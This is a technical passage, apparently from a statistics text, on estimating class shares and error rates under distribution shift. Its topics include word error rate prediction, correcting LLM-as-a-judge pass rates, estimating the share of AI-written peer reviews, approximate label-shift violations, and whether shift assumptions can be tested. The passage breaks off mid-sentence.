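In speech recognition, the label is the sentence the speaker said. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences. Nobody can fill in a confusion matrix with a row and column for each one, let alone invert it, and most sentences in the target data never occur in the source data. Researchers therefore estimate something smaller.

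One option is to estimate how often the recognizer is wrong. The usual measure is the *word error rate*. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) defines it as the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. To count these errors, one aligns the two texts using as few edits as possible. If someone says "the patient has no fever" and the recognizer writes "the patient has a fever", the rate is 20 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors.

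Computing this rate requires correct transcripts, which a new domain usually lacks. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, predict it from two other quantities:

1. An existing network, SONAR, converts both the audio and the transcript into lists of numbers. The first quantity is how similar these lists are.
2. A second, high-quality recognizer transcribes the same audio. The second quantity is the word error rate of the first transcript when the second one counts as correct.

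A regression model then learns to predict the word error rate from the two quantities, using speech with known transcripts. They tried this on more than 40 recognizers. In each round, the regression was trained on nine standard datasets and tested on a tenth and on four harder ones: telemedicine consultations, accented speeches from the European Parliament, simulated air traffic control and noisy audiobooks. In every configuration, the predicted rates were less than 10 percentage points from the true ones. They report improving on the most recent earlier method by more than 50 percent.

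An estimate that is off by a few percentage points can still identify a recognizer that gets a third of the words wrong, but it is much less useful for choosing between recognizers with error rates of 5 and 7 percent. The method also has no identification result. If both recognizers mistranscribe the same drug name in the same way, their transcripts agree, and only comparing them with the audio can reveal the mistake.

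Another option is to ask a question that has a short list of answers. A classifier for a phone line that accepts 20 spoken commands has a 20-by-20 confusion matrix, so the label shift methods can estimate how often callers use each command. They can also estimate how often each speaker in a fixed group appears, provided that everyone in the target data also appears in the source data.

In 2010, Makoto Yamada, Masashi Sugiyama and Tomoko Matsui applied importance weighting to speaker identification, where a person's voice changes between recording sessions. They treated the change as covariate shift, estimated the ratio of target to source density for the voice features, and used it to weight the training examples of a kernel classifier. Covariate shift assumes that the probability of each speaker given the voice features stays the same. This assumption fails if a cold makes one speaker sound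 like another.

### Grading free text with a language model

A written answer to a question is even harder to treat as a class than a spoken sentence. But developers of language models often need only its grade, and they commonly have a second model, the *judge*, mark each answer correct or incorrect. The raw pass rate is the share of answers that the judge marks correct.

The share of answers that an LLM judge accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are correct, unless the judge's mistakes happen to cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, it accepts 60 percent of them. If all of them are correct, it accepts 90 percent. They correct the raw rate with the two-class inversion from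 label shift, treating the judge as the classifier. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. The evaluator estimates both from answers that people have graded.

Those human grades limit how precise the result can be. Suppose the evaluator has 100 correct and 100 incorrect graded answers for this judge, and the true pass rate is 50 percent. Even with unlimited judged answers, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 18 percentage points wide. If people instead graded 200 random answers from the test itself, the interval would be about 14 points wide without the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least 85.4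 percent, and at any pass rate other than 50 percent they must be higher. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

When the raw rate is low, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. Its judge has a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. A raw rate of 6 percent becomes 3.3 percent after correction, but it would become 2.2 percent if the specificity were one percentage point lower.

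The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a commercial transaction agent in which the judge flagged no defects. The formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### Whether a judge's error rates carry over

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new answers as on the graded ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues motivate this by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both. In their main experiment, they split one set of answers at random, so the error rates carried over by construction. Evaluators would like to grade a single set of answers and reuse the error rates for every model, but the judge may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's.

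Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using two judges. In biology, Gemma was actually better by 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the estimated difference in points, with 95 percent intervals for the method that came closest to zero:

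| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++, with human grades for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error worse and put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. They accepted Gemma's correct answers only 9 and 18 points more often than its incorrect ones, compared with 38 and 53 points for Qwen. PPI++ starts from the human grades of a model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust them, so it relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

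The shared correction looked safer for mathematics, since the data did not rule out that each judge graded both models equally well. Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points, but the correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

The problem is larger for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that graded web agents. The judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore score lower at the same success rate. On a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, the correction with shared error rates was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions.

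One remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of record. Ameur and colleagues divided the records into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 graded records, only 21 percent of the target fell in groups with enough data, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 graded records, that share rose to 80 percent and the average error fell to 7.7 points.

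Random checks worked much better. When people graded a random 12 percent of each agent's own records, the average error fell to about 2 points. The method predicts the outcome of every record, then adds the prediction errors on the checked records, divided by the probability of a check. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the evaluator chooses that probability, but the method needs labels from the target.

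Reweighting is an alternative if the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies 448 transfers of a judge's calibration from one subject area to another. Importance weighting worked when the experimenters constructed the shift, but failed between natural subject areas. The paper traces the failure to the text representation used to compute the weights, which illustrates the danger of weighting by features that are not sufficient.

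### The share of AI-written text

Sometimes it is enough to estimate the share of a class. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences came from language models. They treated the reviews as a mixture of human and AI text, measured how often words occur in known examples of each, and used maximum likelihood to find the share of AI text that best fits the whole collection. They estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the review text at four conferences held after the release of ChatGPT.

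They could estimate the share of AI text without deciding who wrote any particular review. In an invented example, a certain adjective appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 3 percent of AI sentences, and 1.2 percent of a collection of 100,000 sentences. The AI share is then (0.012 − 0.01) / (0.03 − 0.01), or 10 percent, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. A sentence that contains the adjective has only a 25 percent chance of being AI text, so classifying it as AI text would usually be wrong. Using many words together makes the estimated share more precise.

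The human examples can come from before ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote them. The researchers generated the AI examples themselves, as a substitute for the text reviewers produced with their own prompts and edits. Human writing can also change. If people picked up the adjective from AI text and began using it in 1.1 percent of their sentences, the same calculation would give an AI share of 14.5 percent instead of 10.

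## When the assumptions hold only approximately

In the adjective example, label shift almost held, but the estimated share of AI text was off by nearly half. The identification proofs do not cover such cases because they require label shift to hold exactly.

An *approximate violation* of label shift is a target in which the class-conditional distributions are only close to their source versions:

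d(q(x|y=j), p(x|y=j)) ≤ ε for every class j.

Here d is some distance between distributions. A convenient choice is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. With ε = 0.05, a kind of image that makes up 30 percent of August's pneumonia cases must make up between 25 and 35 percent of January's. Exact label shift is the case ε = 0.

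### A bias that more data cannot remove

The confusion-matrix method measures the classifier's error rates A in the source and solves b = Aπ for the class shares π. If the target's error rates are really A', the classifier's predicted shares are b = A'π. With unlimited data, the hospital therefore computes

A⁻¹b = A⁻¹A'π = π + A⁻¹(A' − A)π.

The last term is the bias. It contains no sample size, so collecting more images does not reduce it. As with sampling error, inverting A can multiply the violation by up to 1/σ_min, where σ_min is now the smallest singular value of A:

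‖bias‖ ≤ ‖(A' − A)π‖ / σ_min ≤ √2 ε / σ_min.

With two classes the bias has a simple exact form. Let π now be the share of sick patients, s the sensitivity and r the false positive rate, and let Δs and Δr be the changes in these rates between source and target. The estimate is then off by

(π Δs + (1 − π) Δr) / (s − r).

Suppose that 20 percent of target patients are sick, and that the false positive rate is five percentage points higher in the target than in the source:

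| | Source rates 0.9 and 0.1 | Source rates 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate in the target | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Share flagged | 30% | 51% |
| Estimated share of sick patients (truth: 20%) | 25% | 60% |
| Target images at which the standard error equals the bias | about 130 | about 160 |

The better classifier's estimate is off by 5 points and the weaker one's by 40. In both cases the bias exceeds the standard error after fewer than 200 images. If the hospital computes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval with the better classifier, the interval contains the true share in about 90 percent of samples of 50 images, half of samples of 500, and almost no samples of 5,000.

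The formula also shows that the effect of a change depends on how common the disease is. A five-point change in sensitivity would have moved the better classifier's estimate by only 1.25 points, because just a fifth of the patients are sick. When a disease is rare, the error comes almost entirely from changes in the false positive rate. In the outbreak example, a new scanner that raised the false positive rate from 0.05 percent to 5 percent would produce the same estimate of 9.9 percent even if no patient had pneumonia. Changes in the two rates can also cancel, so the better classifier's estimate would have been exactly right if its sensitivity had fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 while its false positive rate rose to 0.15.

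With high-dimensional data, what to compare matters as much as which distance to use. Shifting each of 1,000 independent coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a total variation distance of 0.89, which makes the bound useless. But the bias depends only on the classifier's predictions, and such a shift may barely change them. It therefore makes more sense to apply the definition to f(x) than to x. The value of ε then depends on the classifier and is smaller for one whose predictions are unaffected by differences between scanners.

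Penalized estimates have the same weakness. In the proof of their error bound for RLLS, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show that

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ (2Δ_C‖θ‖ + 2Δ_b) / σ_min,

where θ is the vector of weights minus one, Δ_C and Δ_b limit the errors in the estimated confusion matrix and in the change in predicted shares, and σ_min belongs to the matrix C of joint probabilities. A violation acts like an additional error in the predicted shares. It adds ‖(A' − A)π‖ to Δ_b, and this part remains when the sampling errors have vanished.

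### Confidence regions that cover only sampling error

The bias cannot be detected from unlabeled data, so a confidence region that accounts only for sampling error can be misleading. Li, Han and Ma (2026) developed such a region for the importance weights in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* and tested how it behaves when the label shift assumption fails.

Their method starts with a separate confidence interval for every entry of C and every predicted share in b. An earlier method carried these intervals through the steps of solving the equations, which makes the resulting intervals needlessly wide. Li and colleagues instead keep every weight vector w that satisfies

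C_high w ≥ b_low, C_low w ≤ b_high and w ≥ 0,

where "low" and "high" are the ends of the intervals. They prove that these are exactly the non-negative weights that solve Cw = b for some C and b within the intervals. If all the intervals contain the true values, the region contains the true weights, so its probability of failure is at most the sum of the intervals' probabilities of failure. This holds at any sample size, provided label shift is exact.

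Suppose that half of the source patients are sick and that the classifier has rates 0.9 and 0.1, so the entries of C are 0.45 and 0.05. Say that each entry is uncertain by 0.01, and that the share flagged is 26 percent, give or take two points. Flagged patients then give the constraints

0.46w₁ + 0.06w₂ ≥ 0.24 and 0.44w₁ + 0.04w₂ ≤ 0.28,

and unflagged patients give two more. The smallest and largest values of w₁ that satisfy all four are 0.3 and 0.5, which means that between 15 and 25 percent of target patients are sick. Finding such limits is a *linear program*, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Solving two per class gives the smallest box, or hyperrectangle, that contains the region. In simulations with 200 or more classes, the earlier method's intervals were typically almost 2,000 times as wide.

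Li and colleagues use the weights to build *prediction sets*, lists of labels that should include an image's true label with a chosen probability, here 90 percent. *Conformal prediction* builds these sets by scoring how badly each label fits an image. It uses labeled data the classifier did not train on to find a threshold that 90 percent of true labels score at or below. The set for a new image contains every label that scores at or below that threshold. Under label shift, each labeled example counts toward the threshold in proportion to its class's weight. Because the weights are uncertain, Li and colleagues use the highest threshold that any weights in the region would give.

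Li and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize objects in driving photographs from Singapore and applied them to photographs from Boston. Some of the 15 classes changed in frequency more than others. Trailers, for example, made up 0.15 percent of the objects in Singapore and 3.8 percent in Boston. Even with the true weights, which could be computed from Boston's labels, the prediction sets contained the true label less than 90 percent of the time. This suggests that the objects in a class look somewhat different in the two cities. The sets based on the confidence regions contained the true label more than 90 percent of the time, although the theorem does not apply if label shift fails.

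To find out why, they simulated a violation of known size. The data were points in a plane from five classes, each with a normal distribution, and in the target the variance within every class was 20 percent larger. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the nominal 90 percent sets contained the true label:

| Sample size | Box region, label shift holds | Box region, label shift violated | True weights, label shift violated |
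|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.9 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| 500 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 87.3 |
| 5,000 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 87.2 |
| 50,000 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| 100,000 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 87.2 |

With 50 samples, the weights are so uncertain that the most lenient threshold is much too lenient. The extra coverage this gives happens to exceed the coverage lost to the violation. More data shrink the region and remove the extra coverage, but the violation stays the same, so coverage falls towards the level that the true weights give. A hospital that tested the method on a small sample would see good coverage and might expect more data to improve it.

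Using the true weights does not help either, because the violation also makes the target points fit their classes less well than the labeled source examples do. A threshold that 90 percent of the source examples meet is therefore too strict for the target.

### How far contamination can move maximum likelihood

Lecestre gives a more general guarantee for maximum likelihood, in which label shift need not hold exactly. Suppose that a fraction λ of the target images come from some arbitrary distribution, such as corrupted files or a disease that the source lacks. The other images satisfy label shift, and π is the vector of class shares among them. If the classifier outputs the exact source probabilities and the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

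‖π̂ − π‖₁² ≤ K (λ + (k log(m/k) + ξ)/m),

where m is the number of target images, k the number of classes, and K a constant that depends on how well separated the classes are. The contaminating distribution can be anything, since only its share enters the bound. According to Lecestre, the only earlier robustness guarantee for label shift covered one specific type of contamination.

The same theorem covers two other violations. In the first, the sample contains a limited number of outliers, each of which may come from a different distribution, and λ is their share of the sample. In the second, the target distribution is close to some mixture of the source classes but not equal to it, and the squared Hellinger distance replaces λ. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the total variation distance, so the theorem also applies to approximate violations as defined above, with ε in place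 of λ. The theorem does not cover an adversary who chooses which images to replace after seeing the sample.

For two classes and 10,000 target images, the term k log(m/k)/m is about 0.0017, so contamination makes little difference to the bound as long as it is well below 0.17 percent. With a million images, it must be well below about 0.003 percent. As with the confidence regions, a violation that has little effect in a small sample can account for most of the error in a large one.

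The bound is also on the squared error, so the error itself can be of order √λ, before multiplying by √K. For 1 percent contamination, √λ is 10 percentage points. An invented example shows that this square root is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that half of the source patients are sick and that the classifier flags 55 percent of sick patients and 45 percent of healthy ones. It gives flagged patients a 55 percent chance of disease and the others 45 percent, except for a very rare kind of image that only sick patients produce, to which it gives 100 percent. Nobody in the target is sick, but 1 percent of the images are corrupted in a way that also gets 100 percent. Maximum likelihood then estimates that about half of the target patients are sick. The confusion-matrix method counts each corrupted image only as one more positive prediction and estimates 5.5 percent.

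Lecestre presents the theorem as support for the 2002 observation by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker that maximum likelihood appeared more robust than the confusion matrix. The theorem shows that small contamination has a limited effect, but it does not compare the two methods. The example shows that the confusion matrix can be more robust when a weak classifier occasionally predicts a class with certainty.

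More data can help if the hospital has several sources and most of them satisfy label shift exactly. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, assume that a fraction ε of the labeled sources violate it in arbitrary ways, and that it is not known which sources these are. For each source, they measure how well a mixture of its classes can match the target's inputs. They then make a rough estimate of the class shares, check how much each source's fit changes as the shares move away from that estimate, and discard the sources whose changes differ too much from the rest. The changes are nearly the same across the good sources, which makes the bad ones easier to spot. The bad sources add an error of order √(ε/n) to the bound, where n is the number of examples per source, so their effect disappears as n grows. The user must supply an upper limit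 on ε in advance.

### Weaker assumptions about what stays the same

The analyst can describe a violation, rather than treat it as an error of unknown form, and replace label shift with an assumption that allows it. The table lists three such assumptions, with label shift for comparison. Here z is a set of recorded facts about the patient, such as age and sex, and x is the rest of the input.

| Assumption | Exact statement | Do unlabeled target data identify the class shares? |
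|---|---|---|
| Label shift | q(x, z given y) = p(x, z given y) | Yes, if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent |
| Sparse joint shift | q(x given y, z) = p(x given y, z), where z is a small set of features | Yes, under a stronger independence condition if z is unknown |
| Conditional probability shift | The same equation, and q(y given z) differs from p(y given z) | Yes, if the classes are linearly independent for each value of z |
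| Factorizable joint shift | q(x, z, y) / p(x, z, y) = u(x, z) v(y) for some functions u and v | Not without further constraints, and never with two classes |

In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) proposed sparse joint shift. They give the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, customers leave more often in some states and less often in others, but among those who left in a given state, the other features have the same distribution as before. The label shift assumption fails here if the features differ between states, because the customers who leave now come from a different mix of states.

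The analyst need not know in advance which features have shifted, provided the data rule out every other small set of features that could explain the change. Chen and colleagues prove that the data do so if, given the features in any two candidate sets, the remaining features have linearly independent distributions across the classes. If more than half of the features may shift, two candidate sets can together include every feature, leaving none to distinguish the explanations. Their method, SEES, searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and make the reweighted source inputs match the target inputs. They report that SEES reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66 percent on datasets with natural shifts.

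For X-rays, "a few features" cannot sensibly mean a few pixels, because a new scanner changes all of them. It could mean age and sex. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, describes a simple estimator for the case where z is known and takes few values:

1. Train one classifier on all the source data.
2. Divide the source and target patients into groups by z.
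3. Apply the confusion-matrix method separately in each group.
4. Average the groups' estimates, weighting each by its share of target patients.

The method with groups can correct for the violation in the first example. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 0.9 at any age, but it falsely flags 20 percent of healthy older patients and 5 percent of healthy younger ones. If a third of the source patients and two thirds of the target patients are older, and pneumonia is equally common at all ages, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The ordinary method then estimates that 25 percent of the target patients are sick. The method with groups gives the correct 20 percent, because only the share of sick patients may have changed within each age group.

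But every group needs its own confusion matrix. If 10,000 August patients include about ten pneumonia cases, splitting the patients into ten groups by age and sex leaves about one case per group for estimating sensitivity. Adding variables to z makes the assumption more plausible but the estimates noisier.

A regression model can reduce this difficulty by sharing information between groups. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025) do this for conditional probability shift in *A generalized approach to label shift*. Their assumption excludes the case where only the distribution of z changes, because p(y|x, z) then stays the same and the old classifier needs no correction. In their main example, disease prevalence rises from 40 to 50 percent among older people and falls from 20 to 10 percent among younger people. If the two groups are equally large, overall prevalence stays at 30 percent, so a label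 shift correction based on the true overall prevalence would change nothing, even though the old classifier's probabilities are wrong for both groups.

The correct adjustment applies Bayes' rule within each group:

q(y|x, z) ∝ p(y|x, z) q(y|z) / p(y|z).

If the old model gave a patient a 50 percent chance of disease, the chance is now 60 percent for an older patient and 31 percent for a younger one. To estimate q(y|z), Teisseyre and Mielniczuk assume that it follows a multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. They fit it by alternating between correcting each target patient's probabilities and refitting the regression to them. This works for continuous variables such as exact age, but the result is biased if the regression model is wrong. In tests on simulated data and on hospital records from the MIMIC database, they report higher balanced accuracy than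 label shift methods and SEES, especially when the overall class shares had not changed.

Factorizable joint shift includes both label shift (when u is constant) and covariate shift (when v is constant), so an analyst can assume it without choosing between them. But with two classes, the assumption is too weak to determine the share of sick patients, because for any share between 0 and 100 percent, some factorizable shift produces the observed target inputs. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, proves that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, and extends the theory to numerical labels.

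In the cough example, factorizable joint shift alone does not determine the share of patients with pneumonia. For two classes and a yes-or-no input, the assumption fixes only the odds ratio, which is the odds of coughing among patients with pneumonia divided by the odds among those without it. This ratio was 76 in August. January's data fit label shift with 5 percent of patients having pneumonia, and covariate shift with 0.16 percent. They also fit a case in which half of the patients have pneumonia, and 17.2 percent of those with it and 0.27 percent of those without it cough. The odds ratio is 76 in all three cases. Tasche therefore considers factorizable joint shift unsuitable for estimating class shares unless the analyst adds further constraints.

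### Intervals for every violation up to ε

An analyst who cannot specify the form of the violation can only report every answer consistent with a violation of at most ε. Suppose a classifier with source rates of 0.9 and 0.1 flags 30 percent of a large target sample, and each rate may have changed by up to five percentage points. The estimated share of sick patients is lowest when both rates are five points higher, at (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 18.75 percent, and highest when both are five points lower, at 31.25 percent. This interval contains the true 20 percent, unlike the ordinary confidence interval from a large sample. For the weaker classifier, which flagged 51 percent, the same calculation gives a range of 10 to 100 percent.

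These limits assume unlimited data, so more images cannot bring them closer together. With a finite sample, the hospital must also allow for sampling error. It could do this with the linear constraints of Li and colleagues, by widening the interval for each entry of C to include the possible change in that error rate.

Prediction sets are less sensitive to violations than estimates of class shares are. Under exact label shift, if the hospital sets a separate threshold for each class, coverage within each class will be the same in the target whatever the class shares are. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) confirms this in simulations with 10 and 60 classes. If each class-conditional distribution moves by at most ε in total variation, coverage can fall by at most ε, because coverage is the probability of one set of images and,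 unlike an estimate of class shares, doesn't require dividing by a small singular value. In the simulation of Li and colleagues, ε is 0.067, and coverage with the true weights fell by 2.9 points.

To guarantee 90 percent coverage when ε is 0.05, the hospital can therefore aim for 95 percent in the source, which makes the sets of possible labels larger. When ε reaches 0.10, this method must include every label, so the sets provide no information.

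A method can allow for an unknown label shift and still depend on p(x|y) staying fixed. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) constructs prediction intervals for numerical labels that allow for a family of possible changes in the label distribution. A larger family covers more changes but makes the intervals wider. Where the data allow a reliable estimate of the change, using that estimate can be more efficient. Every change in the family satisfies the label shift assumption, so making the family larger does not protect against a change in p(x|y).

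All such intervals depend on ε, which is unknown and generally cannot be determined from unlabeled target data. Their guarantee is therefore only as credible as the analyst's choice of ε. A small ε gives a narrow interval that may exclude the true value, while a large ε gives a safe interval that is too wide to be useful.

The hospital can partly avoid this problem by working backwards from a decision. Suppose it will open an extra ward if more than 10 percent of patients have pneumonia. With the better classifier and 30 percent flagged, the lowest possible share is (0.20 − ε)/0.8, which exceeds 10 percent if ε is below 0.12. With the weaker classifier and 51 percent flagged, ε must be below 0.05, even though the estimate of 60 percent seems to favor the ward much more strongly. The hospital still has to judge whether its error rates could have changed by 12 percentage points, but a radiologist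 who knows the scanners can discuss that more easily than the value of an abstract distance between distributions.

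## Whether the assumptions can be checked

Whether the hospital should open the extra ward depends on how much its classifier's error rates could have changed since August, which it would rather measure than ask a radiologist to guess. It needs to check separately whether January's data differ from August's, whether they differ in the way the assumption allows, and how far they depart from that assumption. Unlabeled images are often enough to detect a change. They can sometimes refute the assumption of label shift but never that of covariate shift, and at best they put a lower limit on the size of a violation.

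### Detecting a change

A direct comparison of two sets of images works badly, because general-purpose tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore split the task into two steps:

1. Reduce each image to a few numbers.
2. Test whether those numbers have the same distribution in the source and the target.

They tried reducing the data with principal components, random projections, autoencoders, the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier, and a classifier trained to tell source from target. They then compared the resulting numbers either jointly, with a kernel method, or separately, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Running separate tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so they divided the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests.

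They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in ten ways, at several strengths. The ordinary classifier's probabilities, tested separately, worked best overall. This method detected 47 percent of the shifts from 100 target images, 70 percent from 1,000 and 79 percent from 10,000. Separate tests on the raw pixels detected 36, 54 and 72 percent. Some kinds of shift were much easier to detect than others:

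| Change in the target | Detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one class left, some images also rotated, moved or enlarged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Some or all images moderately rotated, moved or enlarged | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| One class partly or wholly removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

Label shift, in the third row, is hard to detect partly because the mildest version removes a tenth of the examples from one of ten classes, which only lowers that class's share from 10 to 9.1 percent.

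The hospital already has a classifier, so it can run this kind of test with almost no extra work. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the test can in principle detect any shift. Otherwise, changes can cancel each other out. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the classifier flags 26 percent of patients when 20 percent are sick. It also flags 26 percent when 30 percent are sick and its sensitivity has fallen to 0.63.

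Detecting a shift does not mean that the classifier has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a network on photographs of objects seen from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their method detected the change, but the network's accuracy did not fall. The method also flagged the official split of MNIST into training and test digits, which researchers usually treat as random. The difference was harmless: the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

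With enough data, a statistical test will detect almost any difference. If the hospital has a million images from each month and the share flagged rises from 26 to 26.3 percent, the difference is nearly five standard errors. Under label shift, that difference would mean the share of sick patients had risen by less than half a percentage point.

### Why no unlabeled data can refute covariate shift

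Let y be the radiologist's reading again, and suppose radiologists adopted a new guideline in January, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). The hospital tests whether covariate shift holds, using labeled August images and unlabeled January images. When it does hold, the test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time.

If the radiologists had kept the old guideline and the January images had been exactly the same, covariate shift would have held, and the test would have raised an alarm at most 5 percent of the time. The test uses only data that have the same distribution under both guidelines, so it also raises an alarm at most 5 percent of the time under the new one. This argument applies to every test, every sample size and every change in p(y|x). The 2010 impossibility theorems use the same reasoning for classifiers.

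Covariate shift allows any change in p(x), so an alarm from the two-step method is not evidence against it, nor is the absence of an alarm evidence for it.

### A violation of label shift that passes every test

Label shift is partly testable, because it requires January's images to be a mixture of August's classes. In an invented example, a classifier gives each image a low, medium or high score. In August, 70 percent of healthy patients scored low, 20 percent medium and 10 percent high. Among sick patients, the figures were 10, 20 and 70 percent. Every mixture of these two groups has 20 percent medium scores, so if 35 percent of January's patients score medium, the label shift assumption is false. With 1,000 January images, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance could not explain the difference. The share of medium scores must have risen by at least 15 points in at least one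 class.

With m possible scores and k classes, the data provide m − 1 independent frequencies. Estimating the class shares uses k − 1 of them, which leaves m − k for checking the assumptions. The basic confusion-matrix method leaves none because it has as many possible predictions as classes. Its equations always have a solution, so the only sign that the assumptions are wrong is a negative estimated share.

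A more thorough check is to reweight August's images by the estimated class weights and train a classifier to tell them from January's. If this classifier does better than chance on held-out images, either the weights are wrong or the label shift assumption is false. But this check can be too strict, because it also detects differences that do not affect the pneumonia classifier's error rates, such as a faint pattern from a new scanner.

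Even the strictest version can miss a serious violation. Suppose that in August the hospital gave the laboratory test only to patients with symptoms, and in January it tests everyone. A fifth of January's positive patients now have X-rays that look like those of August's negative patients:

q(x|y=1) = 0.8 p(x|y=1) + 0.2 p(x|y=0)

The negative patients look the same as before, and 20 percent of all patients are positive. January's images are then distributed as

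q(x) = 0.2 q(x|y=1) + 0.8 p(x|y=0) = 0.16 p(x|y=1) + 0.84 p(x|y=0).

Label shift would produce exactly this distribution of images if 16 percent of patients were positive. Every consistent label shift estimator therefore converges to 16 percent, and the mixture fits perfectly, so no test on the images can reveal the problem. If half of the positive patients had clear X-rays, the same images would come from a population in which 32 percent were positive.

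The hospital would also overestimate its classifier's sensitivity. With source rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the hospital would expect to miss one case in ten. The sensitivity in January is actually 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent, so it would miss more than one in four.

Some methods test the outcome of interest directly rather than an assumption, but they need an assumption of their own. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses only data on operating conditions to test whether a physical system, such as a power grid, is still stable often enough. A network compresses the conditions into a few numbers, and the method raises an alarm if these drift too far from a reference distribution. The guarantee on false alarms requires the distribution of these numbers to stay the same within the stable cases and within the unstable ones, which is again the label shift assumption. When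 Zheng and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption, the decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin.

### Invariance is hard to test even with labels

If radiologists label some of January's images, the hospital can compare q(y|x) with p(y|x). Covariate shift means that the label is independent of the month, given the image. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful general test of conditional independence exists when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent for every distribution with conditional independence, its chance of raising an alarm is also at most 5 percent for every distribution without it. This is true at any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

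Suppose x is a single number, and y = 1 for half of August's patients and 80 percent of January's, apparently regardless of x. Covariate shift could still hold, even though p(y|x) seems to have changed. For example, y might be 1 exactly when the twelfth decimal digit of x is below 5. If such digits are more common in January, the labels can differ while p(y|x) stays the same. A test could examine the twelfth digit, but the rule could depend on a later one. A test that has to be valid for all such rules therefore cannot treat the difference in labels as evidence that p(y|x) has changed.

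The theorem affects the two main assumptions differently. Covariate shift conditions on the image. Images are not strictly continuous, because pixel values are whole numbers, but hardly any image occurs twice, so in practice the assumption is about as hard to test as if they were. Label shift conditions on the class, and Shah and Peters point out that their result does not apply when the conditioning variable takes only a few values. With two classes, the hospital can compare January's pneumonia images with August's in an ordinary two-sample test, and then do the same for the healthy patients. The difficulty returns if the label is continuous, such as a blood test result.

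Testing covariate shift therefore requires a further assumption, for example that nearly identical images have nearly identical chances of a positive reading. Shah and Peters propose a test that needs only two regressions to work well. In the hospital's case, it would go as follows:

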